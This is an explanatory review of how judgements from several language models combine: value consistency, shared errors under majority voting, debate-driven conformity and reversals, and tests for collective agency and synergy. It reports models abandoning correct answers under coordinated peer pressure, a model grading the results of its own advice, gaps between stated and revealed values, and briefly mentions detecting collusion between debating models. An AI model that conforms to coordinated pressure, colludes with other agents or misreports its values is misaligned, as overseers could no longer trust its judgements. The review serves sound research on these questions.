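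Larger models are not always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that models give to related statements respect logical constraints. For example, a broad claim that follows from a specific one should be at least as probable as the specific one. Models often violated these constraints, especially those involving negation, and in three model families larger models often did worse than smaller ones on implication and transitivity. Neither study covers the newest models.

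### Wording and stated values

Simple rewording causes fewer problems than it used to, but averages can hide those that remain. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing the questions left their accuracy unchanged, but 8 to 23% of the answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Changes may also have been hidden in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), in which models choose, for example, whether to move a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no reliable change in how often they put the living creature first, but individual choices could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

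Models' answers to questions about values seem less stable. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a study in which Rupprecht and colleagues gave language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Larger models were generally more consistent, but every model was sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the answer options. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed a model's ranking, or whether it had one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Those models answered without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that do.

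Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested values without relying on paraphrase. They took statements from an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues, which had used them to argue that coherent values emerge as models grow, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B should not prefer B to an improved A, so it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Models preserved the full order in 10% to 80% of cases. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped more than size. The smallest model with reasoning preserved the order in 58% of cases, compared with 41% for the largest model without it.

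The highest and lowest scores in that range both need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but its choices hardly changed between the worst and best versions, and a model that ignored the improvements entirely would pass. The lowest score went to a model without the usual later training. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by its exact probabilities, so the slightest dip counted as a failure, even though its choices closely followed the intended order overall. The study therefore gives better evidence against a precise scale of values than against broad preferences.

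Changing the task has a similar effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, either in a neutral setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' values held, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another, such as lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. When the models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so greater capability did not make the models more stable. Part of the shift may be appropriate, since a model that drafts a video script is writing for someone else. If each component at the refund desk always works under the same instructions, the shop can treat the model under those instructions as the member.

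*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from about 150,000 queries. It reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models and attributes it to training that makes them stable and controllable. A model can have stable core values and still make unstable trade-offs, so this finding contradicts the other results less directly than it seems to. But a refund policy involves trade-offs, for instance between being generous and preventing fraud, and a core of broad values may not settle them.

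### Which assumptions have become safer

Stability under simple rewording has improved most. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question described the action as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Consistency has also improved, especially in models that reason before answering, but GPT-5.4's results show that reasoning can lead a model to give fewer definite answers when they are warranted.

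It has become safer to assume that models answer sincerely on questions of fact. For the best models, a single stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive value of all their other answers, so what they said matched what they did. The assumption is less safe for values. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies that found substantial gaps between the values models state and those their choices reveal. These gaps need not be strategic, but they affect the vote as strategic answers would, because the desk counts a judgement the model would not act on.

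It has become less safe to assume that a model's judgements exist before the vote, for the same reason that consistency has improved. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict those from another, so part of the model's judgement existed before it reasoned and the rest formed during the reasoning.

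For the refund desk, it therefore matters how the shop puts the questions to a model. If Model A answers each connected question in a new conversation, its recorded judgements come from separate lines of reasoning, and it can contradict itself before any vote. If it reasons once and then answers all the questions together, its answers are more likely to be consistent. But another run of Model A might reach different judgements, so the members of the ensemble would then be runs of a model, and the shop would have to store what each run decided.

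## Shared errors and mutual influence among models

If each run of a model can count as a member of the ensemble, the shop can add members by sending more requests. List and Pettit's theorem covers every combination of consistent judgement sets, so it holds whether the models judged separately, copied one another or learned from the same texts. The usual argument for trusting a majority, however, requires the members to make their mistakes independently.

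### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet gave that reason in the 1785 work that also contains his voting paradox. Suppose an odd number n of members answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where k is the number of members who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For three members this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.65 when p is 0.6. As n grows, the probability approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it.

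The result changes if all the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two thirds of refund requests are easy, and each model judges them correctly 80% of the time. The rest are hard, perhaps because the customer's photograph makes intact packaging look torn, and each model judges them correctly only 20% of the time. Each model is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared hard requests |
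|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |

A large panel gets nearly all the easy requests right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at two thirds. The majority is about 80% of the panel in both cases, so the operator can't use its size to tell a correct verdict from a mistaken one.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model even when the models' errors are fully independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so a lower score than the best model's doesn't prove that the models share errors.

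Contradictions are rarer when members agree more often. In the contract case, three members with equally likely judgement sets have a 9% chance of a contradiction if they always judge independently, and about a 5% chance if they share one judgement set half the time and judge independently otherwise. But this sharing also halves the accuracy gained by voting, from about 5 percentage points to 2.4 for members who are right 60% of the time.

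### Evidence that models err together

The best majority vote in *SLMJury* barely beat the best single judge, which could reflect shared errors, unequal accuracy or both. More direct evidence comes from *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote and graded sentences for psychology experiments. Each set of four sentences describes the same scene with a different person in each sentence. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball on a soccer field, and the evaluator judges how plausible each sentence is.

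The study compared six models with eight student researchers, who rated 120 of these sentences. Sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, such as the one about the hockey player, divided the human raters most and were also hardest for the models. On the "somewhat implausible" sentences, the best evaluator reached 57% accuracy. As with the misleading photographs, the difficulty lies in the question, so another judge faces it too. But some of the supposed errors may be defensible, because people disagreed about the same sentences.

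The study also shows what can happen when the same model comments on work and then grades it. In one procedure, an evaluator comments on a set of sentences and the writing model revises it, up to three times. GPT-5.1 appears to have commented on the sets written by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.1 and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, then graded the results. The table gives the share of sets that received the top grade.

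| Writer | Judge | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-5.1's grades show a large improvement, but Qwen3-30B's show almost none. Part of the improvement may be a closer fit to GPT-5.1's particular standards. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the human raters on plausibility about as well as they agreed with one another, and Qwen3-30B agreed with them less, so Qwen3-30B may have missed a real improvement. In either case, GPT-5.1 was grading the results of its own advice, so its final grade is not independent evidence that the advice worked. Baghel and colleagues make the same point about the open models' revised sets, which Qwen3-30B both guided and graded.

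### One model counted several times

Statisticians have a rough way to express how much shared error costs. If every pair of members has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the share of correct votes among n members varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. In the example with the hard requests, ρ is one third. Eleven models are then worth about 2.5 independent ones by this measure, and no number of models is worth more than three.

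Whether copies of a model with different prompts count as several members depends on the purpose of the count. In aggregation theory they do, because they can hold different judgement sets, and three copies can produce the discursive dilemma as easily as three unrelated models. As sources of evidence, three copies may be worth little more than one, since if they all misread the same smudged date, the desk counts a single mistake three times. Prompts that give each copy different information, such as the receipt or the date, should make their errors less correlated than prompts that only change the tone.

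Copies also undermine the fairness that anonymity is meant to guarantee. Suppose the shop runs five copies of Model A and one each of Models B and C. Each copy has one vote, so the rule satisfies anonymity. But if the copies of A agree, they decide every question, and the desk has the same policy as A alone. Lackey's account of group belief has a similar difficulty. Unless copies count as one member, the shop could change what the desk believes by adding more of them.

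### How discussion can reverse a shared leaning

So far, the models have voted without reading one another's answers. When they read them, the number of copies can determine the group's answer, even if every copy starts with the same leaning.

Suppose each copy would pay a disputed refund 30% of the time and refuse it 70% of the time. The copies then read one another's replies in random pairs. When two disagree, the one that would refuse is three times as likely to give way as the one that would pay. If the exchanges continue until all n copies agree, the chance that they agree to pay is

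(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − (1/3)ⁿ).

| Copies | Pay after a vote without discussion | Pay after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% |
| 11 | 8% | 91% |
| 25 | 2% | over 99% |

Voting strengthens the copies' original leaning, while discussion reverses it. Their first answers don't show how each responds to disagreement, and that response matters more as the group grows.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a simple game and found reversals that depend on group size. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters but doesn't mention the larger population.

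The experiment tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, in populations of two to about 10,000 copies of the same model. Running thousands of language models would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 such memories. Most of the results come from simulations based on these probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

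A single Llama agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more Llama agents tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o was close to neutral between "White" and "African", yet its populations settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. In small populations, an early run of matches can settle the outcome, so the outcome tends to reflect the agents' initial biases. In larger populations, agents keep meeting partners with different histories, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to a mixed record.

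The reversal is a clear case of a group settling on something its members lean against when asked alone. The agents keep using the group's word only while their memories are full of it. The probabilities attached to each memory never change in the simulations, so an agent with an erased memory would lean towards "straight" again.

Nothing in the game amounts to endorsement. The agents gain points for matching, and none could identify the convention as the population's, because none knows that there is a population. To avoid triggering safety training, the researchers prompted the model to predict what "Player 1" will do, so the starting "preference" is partly a forecast about someone else. In a variant where agents also exchanged short justifications, larger populations still developed stronger biases, but Flint and colleagues say that further testing is needed to determine whether reversals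 occur there.

### Groups that discuss moral questions

In other experiments, models argue in ordinary language, so they can give reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked whether groups of models are more willing than single models to harm one person to benefit many. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) compared single models with groups on a wider set of moral statements. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues asked whether debate brings models closer to human moral preferences.

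| | Members | Rounds | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keshmirian and colleagues | 2 or 3 copies of one of six models | 6 | Rate how acceptable an action is, from 1 to 7 |
| Erisken and colleagues | 6 copies of one model, or 6 different models | 4 | Rate agreement with 90 statements, from 1 to 7 |
| Todorov and colleagues | 5 different models | up to 5 | Choose whom a self-driving car should spare, in 1,000 dilemmas |

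In the first experiment, groups of models rated direct, personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, as more acceptable than single models did. The odds that a rating exceeded any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for single models. Ratings of indirect harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch, did not change significantly. The shift in personal dilemmas was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds rose about fivefold, and smallest for GPT-4.1, for which it was significant only in groups of three. Overall, ratings did not differ reliably between pairs and groups of three.

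Because the members were copies of one model, the shift can't come from combining different opinions. Averaging the copies' separate ratings would, on average, give the single model's rating. The results show that discussion made high ratings more common, but not that the group gave any dilemma a rating that a single copy would never give it.

Erisken and colleagues removed one possible explanation for such differences by also telling the single models that they belonged to a group. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. For most of them, the single model's answers still did not reliably predict the answers of six copies in discussion. The groups tended to move towards the ends of the scale, and mixed groups often differed from the average of their members. A mixed group can differ from that average and still agree with one of its members, so such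 a difference is weaker evidence of a new position than a reversal among copies.

In the debates about self-driving cars, the five models first voted privately. They all agreed in 364 of the 1,000 dilemmas before debate and in 947 after it. Todorov and colleagues then measured how much each of nine attributes, such as a person's age or the number of lives at stake, changed the probability of being spared. They compared these effects with those in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. The average distance from the human effects was 0.209 for the models' pooled first votes and 0.315 for the groups' decisions. Todorov and colleagues attribute the increase to "norm collapse", in which debate replaces graded preferences with simple rules such as always saving humans over animals.

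Part of that change may come from majority voting rather than debate. If four of the five models would always spare the humans and one never would, the pooled votes would show an 80% preference, but a majority vote without discussion would already spare the humans every time. It is fairer to compare the individual models' votes before and after debate. Their average distance from the human effects rose from about 0.277 to 0.313, roughly a third of the headline increase. The whole rise came from Qwen, whose distance went from 0.111 to 0.320, while the other four models' average distance fell slightly.

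Debate made the models more alike. The effect favouring humans over animals began at 0.14 for Llama and at 1, the maximum, for Grok, but ended at 0.95 or higher for all five models. The effect of social status, as in a choice between saving a doctor and saving a homeless person, ended between 0.15 and 0.21. Every model had started above that range, so the group reached a position that none of its members had held. On any single dilemma, however, there were only two options, and the group's choice always had at least one supporter from the start. The new position appears only across many decisions, as it did in the shop's terms of sale.

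### Why the models moved, and whether they kept the position

A model might change its answer because it hears a good argument or because it is outnumbered. In the debates about self-driving cars, the odds of a model changing its vote were about 27 times as high if it began in the minority as if it began in the majority, after controlling for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments. Any process that usually ends in agreement will produce such a gap, because the smaller side has fewer members to persuade. The figure therefore shows that majorities won, but not that being outnumbered was enough to change any model's vote.

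Erisken and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave. Claude 3.5 Haiku cited agreement with the group in about 63% of the relevant responses and Llama in 43%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek and 0.2% for Gemini. These stated reasons may not accurately explain the models' behaviour. The researchers also chose a prompt that usually produced a single answer by the fourth round, so the instructions themselves encouraged convergence.

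In another arrangement, the models communicated only with a supervisor, which summarised the others' answers and tried to bring them to agreement. The group's reasoning did not reliably become more like the supervisor's. When the researchers told the supervisor to push the models away from their first answers, appeals to the group rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. A supervisor can therefore change how a group decides without making the result match its own position, which makes it harder to argue that one component must represent whatever the group settles on.

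Keshmirian and colleagues came closest to testing whether members still hold the group's position after a discussion. They asked each model to reflect privately on the exchange and give a final rating. The models had less reason to conform in private, but they were still reflecting on the discussion. The other two experiments recorded only the members' votes or ratings during the discussion. None of the three tested whether a model kept the group's position when given the same dilemma in a new conversation, without the transcript. With unchanged weights and no stored record of the discussion, there is little reason to expect that it would.

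The models gave reasons, which is one part of endorsement. Keshmirian and colleagues had an ethics expert check a small sample of the arguments and a language model check a larger one, and found that the arguments were coherent and matched the ratings. But the groups do not seem to have adopted a utilitarian principle, which would also make them more impartial between strangers and people close to them. In the results for each model, five of the six became more willing to harm someone for a greater good, but none became significantly more impartial and three became less so. The paper also reports a pooled increase in impartiality, which is hard to reconcile with those results. Llama groups also became more favourable to some decisions with worse overall outcomes.

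Another test reversed both the statement and the rating scale. One statement says it is morally correct to cause people extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. The reversed version says it is correct to let the millions suffer rather than run the experiment. A respondent with a settled view should give about the same number both times, but many models' ratings shifted considerably, and so did the groups'. The two versions aren't exact opposites, since someone could reject both. Erisken and colleagues suggest that the models may react mainly to whichever harm comes first. If so, the groups' agreement was a shared reaction to the wording and gives little reason to attribute a policy to them.

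### A spokesperson under pressure

Many systems leave the final answer to one model that reads the others' opinions, as the writer at the refund desk might. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested such a model with five peers. The questions had known answers and covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. The researchers varied how many peers they told to argue for a particular wrong answer.

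The six models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Most withstood one or two misleading peers out of five but lost much of their accuracy when three argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, Gemma 3 answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The larger Qwen model's accuracy on bias questions whose answer was clear from the text fell by about 10 percentage points when a single misleading peer lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs.

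Deferring to peers is sometimes reasonable. If a representative and its five peers were equally reliable and independent, three peers disagreeing with it would make a tie, and four would favour the majority. Three independent peers would also be unlikely to choose the same wrong answer out of ten by coincidence. But the misleading peers were instructed to agree, so the representative was treating coordinated opinions as separate evidence. Copies with a shared error could mislead it in the same way. Peers from its own model family may be especially persuasive, since the larger Qwen model misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did on several tasks.

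The group did not form a new position here, because the researchers planted the wrong answer and the misleading peers stated it from the start. The representative often gave an answer it would not have given alone, but the experiment ended with that answer, so it doesn't show whether the representative would have kept to it, or whether the system would have acted on it or corrected it later. For a group agent in Pettit's sense, a spokesperson that follows the majority may be doing its job. Ko and colleagues instead treat the representative as a decision-maker, whose job is to find the right answer. A developer has to decide which role the final model has, because the same deference can be faithful reporting by a spokesperson and a failure of judgement by a decision-maker.

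### Judgements that change during the procedure

An aggregation rule takes the members' judgement sets as given. One way to include discussion is to add a step D that turns the members' initial sets into revised ones. The group's position is then F(D(J₁, …, Jₙ)), where F is the rule that combines the revised sets. If the result depends only on the initial sets, the two steps together are an aggregation rule, and the impossibility theorem applies to them.

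The experiments show two reasons why this is not enough. First, every member of the Llama populations began with the same leaning, and the group settled on the opposite. If the inputs are those initial leanings, the combined rule violates unanimity, which most aggregation theorems assume. If the inputs are the final choices, the rule respects unanimity, but the reversal happened before it was applied. Second, groups with the same initial judgement sets can reach different positions, because the number of copies, the order in which they meet and the length of their arguments can also affect the result.

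A deliberative theory needs to start from how each member would respond to what it might hear. The 1,365 probabilities that Flint and colleagues recorded for each model are a small example of such a description. For very large populations, they describe the game with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts the agents that leave memory k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. A population stops changing when the two are equal, as they are when every memory contains only one of the two words. For some pairs of words, both forms of consensus are stable, and the starting point determines which one a large population reaches. For a few, Llama populations never settled at all.

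Simpler theories of mutual influence assume that each member moves towards an average of the others' views. If so, the group can never leave the range of its members' starting positions. Averaging therefore could not have produced the effect of social status that the five debating models converged on, and it could not explain why copies that start with the same leaning end with the opposite one.

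Describing members by their responses also changes what it means for a group's attitudes to supervene on those of its members. A group of three copies and a group of eleven can reach opposite positions even when their members have the same dispositions. List and Pettit's claim still holds if the group's attitudes also depend on how many members there are and how they interact. But a developer who tests each model alone, or even three copies together, would not learn what eleven copies will decide.

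If all the members hold the same consistent set of judgements after discussion, the discursive dilemma can't arise. But in the experiments, the models reached agreement on one question at a time, with a new discussion for each. A refund desk that worked this way could still make unanimous rulings that contradict its past ones.

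## Tests for a policy held by the whole system

Tests of single components can miss what a group will decide, so researchers have proposed ways to examine the group directly. One checks whether a single goal predicts the group's behaviour, and another measures information that is available only from the members taken together.

### One agent in place of many

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when a simpler causal model that replaces the group with one goal-directed agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions. The model must do more than fit past behaviour, because a thing can serve a purpose by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas an agent would act differently if it knew its actions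 had different effects.

The framework starts from a *causal game*, a diagram of which variables influence which. The variables are decisions, chance events and payoffs. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for a chance event is its odds, and the mechanism for a decision is a policy. At the refund desk, a particular refusal is the value of a decision, and the rule that turned the form into a refusal is the mechanism. Overriding one refusal doesn't change the rule, but changing how customers respond to refusals gives an agent a reason to adopt a different one.

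In this framework, a decision belongs to an agent if its policy is the best response to some utility function in every context. This condition alone excludes nothing, because any behaviour is a best response for an agent that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it follows different policies in at least two contexts.

*Abstraction* links the detailed model of the group to the simple one. A mapping τ translates the values of the detailed variables, for example three votes into one decision, and a mapping ω translates interventions. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

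P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. A tester must get the same probabilities by intervening on the group and then simplifying the result as by intervening on the simple model directly. If a model has several equilibria, it gives several sets of probabilities, and all of them must match. The abstraction is *strong* if some intervention on the group corresponds to every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms.

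### The actor and the critic

In actor-critic learning, the critic predicts the reward for each possible action. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, not the actual reward. The critic's payoff depends on how close that prediction is to the actual reward.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 80% of the time and action 0 does so 20% of the time. The chance of a reward is 90% in the good state and 10% in the other. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. If a tester swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and critic together match the single agent for every setting of these probabilities, which makes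 the one-agent model a strong abstraction of the pair.

The proof solves a problem that Kenton and colleagues described. If a diagram shows the critic as the only agent, the usual analysis of incentives implies that the system is not trying to influence the state, even though it gets its reward by doing so. Kenton and colleagues proposed a coarser diagram with one agent but did not show why this simplification was legitimate.

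The match depends on the critic being accurate about both actions. A critic isn't penalized for being far too pessimistic about an action the actor never takes, so the pair could stay with the worse action indefinitely. The formal example rules this out by giving the critic correct predictions for both actions. The one-agent model also contains no critic, so it can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic in the pair.

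A shared goal does not guarantee a collective agent either. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each receive a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both start with option 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick option 1 for both, so treating the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The prediction becomes correct if each agent assumes that the other will adapt. Whether two refund models with identical goals pass the test could therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

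### What the framework implies for frozen models

Proposition 16 in the paper gives conditions under which combining parts cannot produce a non-trivial agent. Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction of the group, and

- the simple model preserves every distinction among the inputs to the decision, and
- the mechanisms of the parts that make the decision stay the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

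Then the decision in the simple model does not belong to a non-trivial agent.

Because the abstraction is strong, each context in the simple model results from some intervention on the group. The parts keep the same policies under all these interventions, so they respond to the same inputs with the same probabilities. The simple model keeps every distinction among those inputs, so its decision must also follow the same policy in every context. The decision therefore cannot be that of a non-trivial agent, which would need different policies in at least two contexts.

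Deployed language models usually have frozen weights, so the result seems to apply to many ensembles. Suppose organised fraudsters start to exploit the refund desk. If the voters' weights and instructions stay the same, each form gets the same votes and the same result as before, and adding more frozen voters would not make the desk adapt.

But a single frozen model does no better than a group on this test, since its policy is also the same in every context. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent once training has ended, while the training process is one. They treat thermostats similarly. An installed thermostat does not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form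 an agent. By the same reasoning, the refund desk and the shop that adjusts it would together be an agent even if the desk alone were not, which fits the developer view. Proposition 16 rules out adaptation without a source, but it gives no reason to think a group is less of an agent than its members.

A frozen language model can behave differently if its prompt contains a warning about fraud. Whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether the tester treats the warning as an input or as part of the context that sets the day's policy. If it is an input, the model has one fixed policy for all combinations of warnings and forms, and the proposition applies. If it is part of the context, the model does adapt, and the second condition fails. The proof also assumes that the inputs in the simple model include everything relevant that the parts read, so it does not cover a warning that the tester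 left out of the simple model.

The same choice arises for memory. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that searches for cheese over many rounds and adapts to a lasting change by learning from earlier rounds. A refund desk that stored the outcomes of its refunds and read them before each vote could adapt similarly, even if none of its models changed. A tester who looked at one request at a time would miss this adaptation.

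### Countries as collective agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested their framework in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of a country that pollutes at level q has the utility

aᵢq − bᵢq² − dᵢQ²,

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries, and aᵢ, bᵢ and dᵢ describe the citizen's preferences. An intervention lowers some citizens' aᵢ, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model works out the equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model gives each country one utility function of the same form, and a neural network learns from 1,000 sampled interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences change the country's. The table gives the average error on 500 new interventions, added up over the five countries.

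| Voting mechanism | How a country sets its level | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Highest total utility, with payments that reward honest reports | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | The median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | The preferences of one citizen drawn at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

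The baseline always predicts the level of pollution that would have occurred without the intervention. Beating this baseline shows that the one-agent models carry useful information, but not that the idea of agency contributed anything. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the interventions might have done equally well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The comparison matters because List argues that we have reason to believe in group agents when we cannot explain behaviour without them.

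The VCG result was also certain in advance, apart from estimation error. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country behaves exactly like one very large citizen. Median voting had no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative. Under a random dictator, whoever decides has a coherent goal, but the goal changes with each draw, and one cannot tell from the interventions whose it is.

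Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss routers, but a router, like the random dictator, lets one member decide each case. The comparison suggests checking what the router's choice depends on. If it depends on something the tester can't observe, such as how much of a usage limit a customer has left, a single goal will probably predict the system's behavior badly. If it depends on the request, the tester can include the request in the simple model and may predict the behavior well. For example, if a router sends suspicious requests to a strict model and the rest to a lenient one, the desk might look like one agent that worries about fraud. If the router divided the same requests by length, only a very strange goal would fit the desk's behavior.

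The paper suggests applying the framework to groups of language models, for instance to check whether two models meant to oppose each other in a debate are colluding, but it reports no such test. The framework's models also describe equilibria, so they do not capture how a group changes while its members are still learning.

### Measuring synergy

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for *synergy*, meaning information about an outcome that several sources provide together but none provides alone. Suppose the desk flags a form when exactly one of two models finds a problem, and each finds a problem in half of the forms, independently of the other. All the information about the flag is then synergistic, because the two answers together determine it but neither reveals anything about it alone.

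For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the total divides into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

I is the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much the sources reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Redundant information is available from either source, as when two copies of a model always give the same answer. A researcher can measure what each of the two sources provides alone and what they provide together, but these three measurements are not enough to determine four unknowns, so the researcher also has to choose a definition of redundancy. A common one sets it equal to the smaller of the amounts the two sources provide alone.

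Riedl applied the idea to groups that change over time. One of his measures takes every pair of agents and asks how much of the information about their next guesses is available only from both current guesses together. Another uses the group's total error V and the individual guesses X₁ to Xₙ:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)].

S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the total from each guess measured separately. That total counts shared information once for each agent that has it, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

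In the main experiment, groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents tried to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50 and then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents did not know how many others there were or what they had guessed. If all ten react to the feedback the same way, the total keeps jumping past the target, so they do better with complementary roles. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents got only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also got a persona. In the third, each agent got a persona and was told to think about what the others might do.

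The typical score on the group-error measure, corrected for chance, was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence for individual groups was more mixed. About 32% of groups passed a test on the pairwise measure, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Only 3.5% passed on the group-error measure, although a test that pooled the groups was still highly significant.

The pairwise results also depended on the method. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed each agent's trend over time. Only the groups told to think about others then lacked significant synergy. When he instead corrected for the behaviour of simulated agents that followed a fixed search rule, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy. Riedl considers the second correction stricter and more relevant. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in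 information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that the theory does not settle what counts as a part, which outcome to use, over what period to measure it, or how to define redundancy.

Personas gave the agents more stable differences, and the instruction to think about others increased these further. That instruction also made the group more coordinated, since the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in that condition. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, which Riedl interprets to mean that groups need both different roles and a common aim.

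Of the four other models he tested, three solved the task in 51 to 75% of runs, and the small Llama 3.1 8B solved it in at most 14%. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because there is no whole number between them. The results probably conflicted because the other agents had changed their guesses. An agent in this position could hardly state how the group divided its roles.

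### Why neither test shows endorsement

Counting votes is enough to produce synergy. At the original refund desk, if each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, one vote provides about 0.19 bits of information about the decision, and all three together provide 1 bit. That is about 0.43 bits more than the sum of what each vote provides alone. Riedl warns that synergy is a structural property found in simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

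Single models also show synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe experiments by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found it between *attention heads*, small units inside a language model that combine information from different parts of a text. Synergy was strongest in the model's middle layers, and disabling the most synergistic heads did disproportionate damage on complex tasks. Finding synergy in an ensemble therefore does not distinguish the ensemble from one of its component models.

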